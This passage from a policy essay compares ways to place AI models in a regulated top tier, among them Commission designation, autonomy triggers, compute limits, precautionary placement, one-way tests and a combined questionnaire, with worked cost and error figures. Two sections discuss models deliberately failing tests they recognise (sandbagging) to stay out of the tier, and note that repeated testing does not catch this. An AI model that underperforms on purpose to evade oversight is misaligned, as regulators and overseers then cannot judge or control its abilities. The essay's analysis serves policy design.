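The European Commission can also put a general-purpose model in the top tier by decision, whatever its training compute. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which, as Bommasani and colleagues summarise them, include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the cost, duration and energy use of training, the results of evaluations, and the model's reach in the market. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* also mentions scalability and access to tools. The Commission accepts there that a model below the compute threshold can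 pose systemic risk through its reach or through scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent.

A low benchmark score matters less here because it is only one of several indicators. The evidence also comes from more people, since the developer knows the number of parameters, companies that sell access know how many customers they have, and independent scientists may notice an ability that the developer missed. The Commission can act without waiting for an alert from its scientific panel.

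Developers could still influence some of the indicators. The Act presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users. A company with 12,000 business customers would exceed that threshold, but if it sold through three resellers instead, it might report only three users. An open-weight model may have no registered users. Bommasani and colleagues note that the developer of such a model may not know how widely people use it, so a regulator would need another way to monitor the market.

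The bigger weakness is how much Annex XIII leaves to the Commission's discretion. It doesn't say, for example, how many users outweigh a poor score in hacking. Without an exact formula, developers can't easily predict whether a model will be designated, but if the Commission published one, they could design around it. Officials also have to notice a model before they can designate it. They might designate the old chatbot because it has 100 million users, and its developer would then have to assess weapons risks that hardly exist. They couldn't designate the biological model unless they first treated it as general-purpose.

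European developers can contest a designation by asking for a reassessment after six months, if they have new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Many developers could release a successor in that time, so the reassessment may come too late to help much. But outsiders can spot mistakes because the Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier, whereas the NSA's classifications are secret.

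### What a system can do without permission

Ansari reviewed European, American and British compute rules and found that none attached a duty to inference. A legislature could fill this gap by basing a tier on what the operator allows a system to do. For example, a system might enter the tier if it can act on outside computers for more than an hour without a person's approval, or if it has more than 50 million users.

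This trigger needs no benchmark, because an inspector can read an agent's permissions from its settings and check its logs to see how long it worked alone. The operator and the company that hosts the model have this evidence. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found that 15 rely on technology that large commercial providers already use. But he rated none adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Users of an open model can also fine-tune away any controls built into the model.

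Honest operators could easily follow the rule, but it would also be easy to evade. An operator could pay someone to click "approve" every 59 minutes, or spread 5,000 agents over 50 accounts. Cloud companies can identify the few customers who rent thousands of chips for a training run, but Ansari points out that inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them automated. Checking them all would also intrude on the privacy of ordinary users.

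The trigger also covers many harmless systems, such as a program that compares prices overnight and reorders printer paper, which has both tools and autonomy. Requiring a minimum number of agents would exclude most such programs, but it would also exclude a single very capable agent. The rule would not cover the distilled copy at release, because the developer publishes it without tools and users add them later. A duty that begins when tools are added has to fall on those users, and the ones who intend to attack a hospital will ignore it.

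Limits on processing speed look like a simpler way to catch large groups of agents. Three of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain such limits. The Scher agreement would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100 chips. *A Narrow Path* would regulate computing above 10^17 operations a second, which is roughly 100 H100s at top speed, and ban it above 10^19. *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher.

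The 5,000 agents would stay well below that. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the agents' model has 8 billion parameters and each agent produces 100 tokens a second, together they need

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 100 × 5,000 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second,

which is less than a tenth of 10^17. Eight H100s could do this work at top speed. Real chips run slower, so the group might need more than 16, but its operator could split them between two sites. Speed limits can identify very large installations, but a regulator who is worried about small agents has to count the agents.

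### Keeping a model in until the danger is ruled out

AI developers already use tiers of their own. Their safety frameworks set levels at which a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four kinds:

| Kind of threshold | What crosses it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A certain amount of training | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
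| Capability | A named ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, contagious pathogen | Leaves out how people will use the system |
| Risk | A given probability of a given amount of harm | AI has no long accident record to estimate it from, unlike aviation |
| Outcome | A model that could uniquely enable a particular route to an intolerable outcome | Depends on imagining the right routes |

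Capability thresholds were the most common type of threshold in early 2025. They normally require testing, but a developer can decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking ability as a precaution. That August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and in September it placed Astra at that level.

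A precautionary rule changes what an uncertain score means. In the last section's example, the law covered any model that completed at least 50 of 100 tasks, and a model with a 55% chance at each task had about a 13% chance of escaping. Suppose the law instead keeps a model in the tier unless the result shows, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate is below 50%. The standard error of a score of 42 is about 4.9 points, so the upper limit on the true rate is

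42 + 1.645 × 4.9 ≈ 50.1,

and the model stays in. It has to score 41 or less to leave. A model with a true rate of 55% would do that about once in 300 attempts, and a developer that tried five times would have less than a 2% chance of success, compared with about an even chance under the original rule.

The margin protects only against chance variation in scores. A model that deliberately fails when it recognises a test may score 20, and no reasonable margin would keep it in the tier. A regulator who suspects this needs other evidence, such as the model's training data or its performance after further training.

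Under the companies' own frameworks, the developer chooses the ability, runs the tests and decides whether they rule out the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that these frameworks often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high. A developer can also rewrite its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient. ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards for every framework and not lower them from one cycle to the next.

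Nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous ability, so if a legislature applied the precautionary rule to every model, all 2,000 new models in the earlier example would start in the top tier and many would never leave. The rule should therefore require a specific reason for suspicion before a model enters the tier. Training on virus data or distillation from a model already in the tier would be enough.

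It also needs ways for a model to leave other than by scoring low. A developer could show that the model produces only images, or that freely available models already have the same ability, so keeping one more model in the tier protects nobody. Officials could also remove a model from the tier after defenders had fixed the weakness it exploited. The Commission's questions and answers allow for something like this, saying that the set of models with systemic risk may change as society adapts to more advanced models.

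### Tests that can only raise a tier

Anti-doping authorities can ban an athlete on the basis of a failed test alone, but they don't let a clean test cancel other evidence. The US Anti-Doping Agency banned the cyclist Lance Armstrong for life in 2012, largely on the testimony of former teammates, even though he had passed drug tests for years.

An AI law could treat scores in the same way. A high score on a hacking test would put a model in the top tier, but a low score would never be enough to remove one. This is because breaking into a test network shows that a model has the ability to do so, while failure may reflect a lack of ability, poor tools, too few attempts or deliberate underperformance.

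Repeated tests show the benefit and the price. Suppose that a test identifies 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that one positive result is enough. After three independent tests, the share of dangerous models identified is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%,

and the share of harmless models flagged is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If 100 models, five of them dangerous, take all three tests, the regulator catches nearly all five, along with about 14 harmless ones. A single test would catch three or four of the dangerous models and about five harmless ones. These figures hold only if the tests are independent. A model that recognises one test and deliberately fails it will probably do the same in the other two, in which case repeating the test does not help the regulator catch it.

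One-way tests also need another rule to set each model's starting tier. Sandbagging can't get the large model out of the tier, because its training compute already puts it there, but it can keep out the biological model, which starts outside and moves up only if it scores high. Developers whose models start outside the tier would avoid testing, so regulators would have to make the tests compulsory or run them themselves. They could run them on open models without the developer's cooperation.

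Over time, the top tier would fill with old models unless the law let them leave on grounds other than their scores. A model that helped people find software flaws in 2026 might add nothing to the tools that everyone has in 2029, but its high score would still be on record. An expiry date would help by letting a model leave after, for example, three years unless the regulator gave a current reason to keep it.

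### Five systems under seven rules

The table shows which of the five systems each design would place in the top tier. The designation row follows EU law, and the row on tools, autonomy and reach uses the invented rule above. The precautionary row assumes that a model or group enters the top tier only when there is a specific reason for suspicion.

| Design | Large model | Distilled copy | Biological model | Old chatbot | 5,000 agents |
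|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations, unless rebutted | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Better than every model in wide use for 12 months | Yes | Yes, for four months | No | No | No |
| Designation on several indicators | Yes | If officials notice it | No, unless they treat it as general-purpose | Possibly | If officials notice them |
| Tools and autonomy, or 50 million users | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
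| In until the danger is ruled out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-way tests alone | Yes | If someone tests it | If someone tests it for biology | No | If someone tests them as a group |
| Combination described below | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it has other duties | Yes |

Every design covers the large model, so the choice of design matters mainly for the other four models. The compute presumption makes three serious omissions. Precautionary placement makes none, but only because it assumes that someone has already found the reason for suspicion. For the biological model, this means assuming that somebody asked the university team what data it had used.

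A short questionnaire could supply those reasons. Before publishing a model or launching a large group of agents, a developer or operator would report the training compute, any hazardous data, any larger model it had learned from, the tools it would supply and the number of agents it planned to run. Four answers would place a system in the top tier provisionally:

- more than 10^25 operations of training compute;
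- distillation from a model in the tier;
- training data or functions on a list of hazards;
- more than a set number of agents that can act without approval.

The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence about the system, but not with a low score alone. A high score on anyone's test would bring in a model that the questionnaire had missed, and the regulator could designate other models. A service with tens of millions of users would have separate duties on problems such as self-harm and emotional dependence, whatever tier its model was in.

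Most of the cost depends on how many systems stay in the tier. Suppose developers release 2,000 models a year, as in the earlier example, and ten exceed the compute threshold. The questionnaire costs $1,000 per model, a full assessment $100,000, and the duties of the top tier $1 million a year. The other answers flag 100 more models, and the assessments clear 80 of those.

| Step | Number of models | Cost each | Total |
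|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 2,000 | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Full assessment | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Duties of the top tier | 30 | $1 million | $30 million |
| All steps | | | $42 million |

The combination costs about four times as much as covering only the ten largest models, at $10 million, and about 2% as much as imposing the full duties on all 2,000. Whether the extra $32 million is worth it depends on the 20 models it adds. If the duties prevent a fifth of the expected harm and a disaster would do $10 billion of damage, the 20 models need a combined yearly chance of disaster of at least

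$32 million / (0.2 × $10 billion) = 1.6%,

or about 1 in 1,250 each. For a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage, the figure would be 1 in 125,000. These sums leave out the regulator's staff and the cost of delaying useful models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that technically knowledgeable officials could grant fast exemptions, which would reduce the delay.

Some gaps would remain, because a developer can lie on the questionnaire and a foreign one may not fill it in. Someone who downloads the distilled copy could also build a group of agents from it without telling anyone. Tests of published models would find some false answers, but only after the weights were out. For harm from downloaded models, the rule can do little more than give defenders early warning.

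### Who updates the line, and how often

Any number in these rules will go out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.6 between six-monthly reviews of the threshold, or about 2.5 between annual ones. If nobody revised the law for nine years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 4,096.

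The European Commission has no fixed schedule for updating its thresholds, but under Article 51 it must amend them "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can also update the Annex XIII criteria under Article 52, and it says it could add new thresholds alongside the existing one. The Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object, so even urgent changes take months. The version of the AI Act in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25. The Commission's powers are stronger than California's annual recommendations and the FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds but not lower them.

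ARI proposes a fixed cycle for reviewing the compute threshold, after which the regulator, with technical help from CAISI, would move to a definition based on capability. Its whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A fixed cycle is better than reviewing the threshold "when necessary", because officials who have to publish a decision on a set date can't avoid the question while developers lobby them. Expiry would force Congress to reconsider the law, but it is riskier, because a deadlocked Congress could let the duties lapse without deciding that they were unnecessary.

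Proposals also disagree about which way the threshold should move. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising the compute threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold suits a rule for studying whatever is new, but not a rule aimed at a known danger, so a law could keep two thresholds. The higher one would rise with the largest training runs, and models above it would get early scrutiny. Models above the lower one would get a short test for abilities that worried officials the year before.

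Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators must be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its threshold. If most of a model's ability came from inference, no training compute threshold would sort models well. But changing the measure can decide which companies the law covers, so it is more political than adjusting a threshold. A technical agency could reasonably adjust thresholds every six months and add an urgent hazard to the list for a limited time. A new measure should go through public consultation, and the legislature should be able to reject it. Reviewing the choice of measure every two or three years would probably be often enough.
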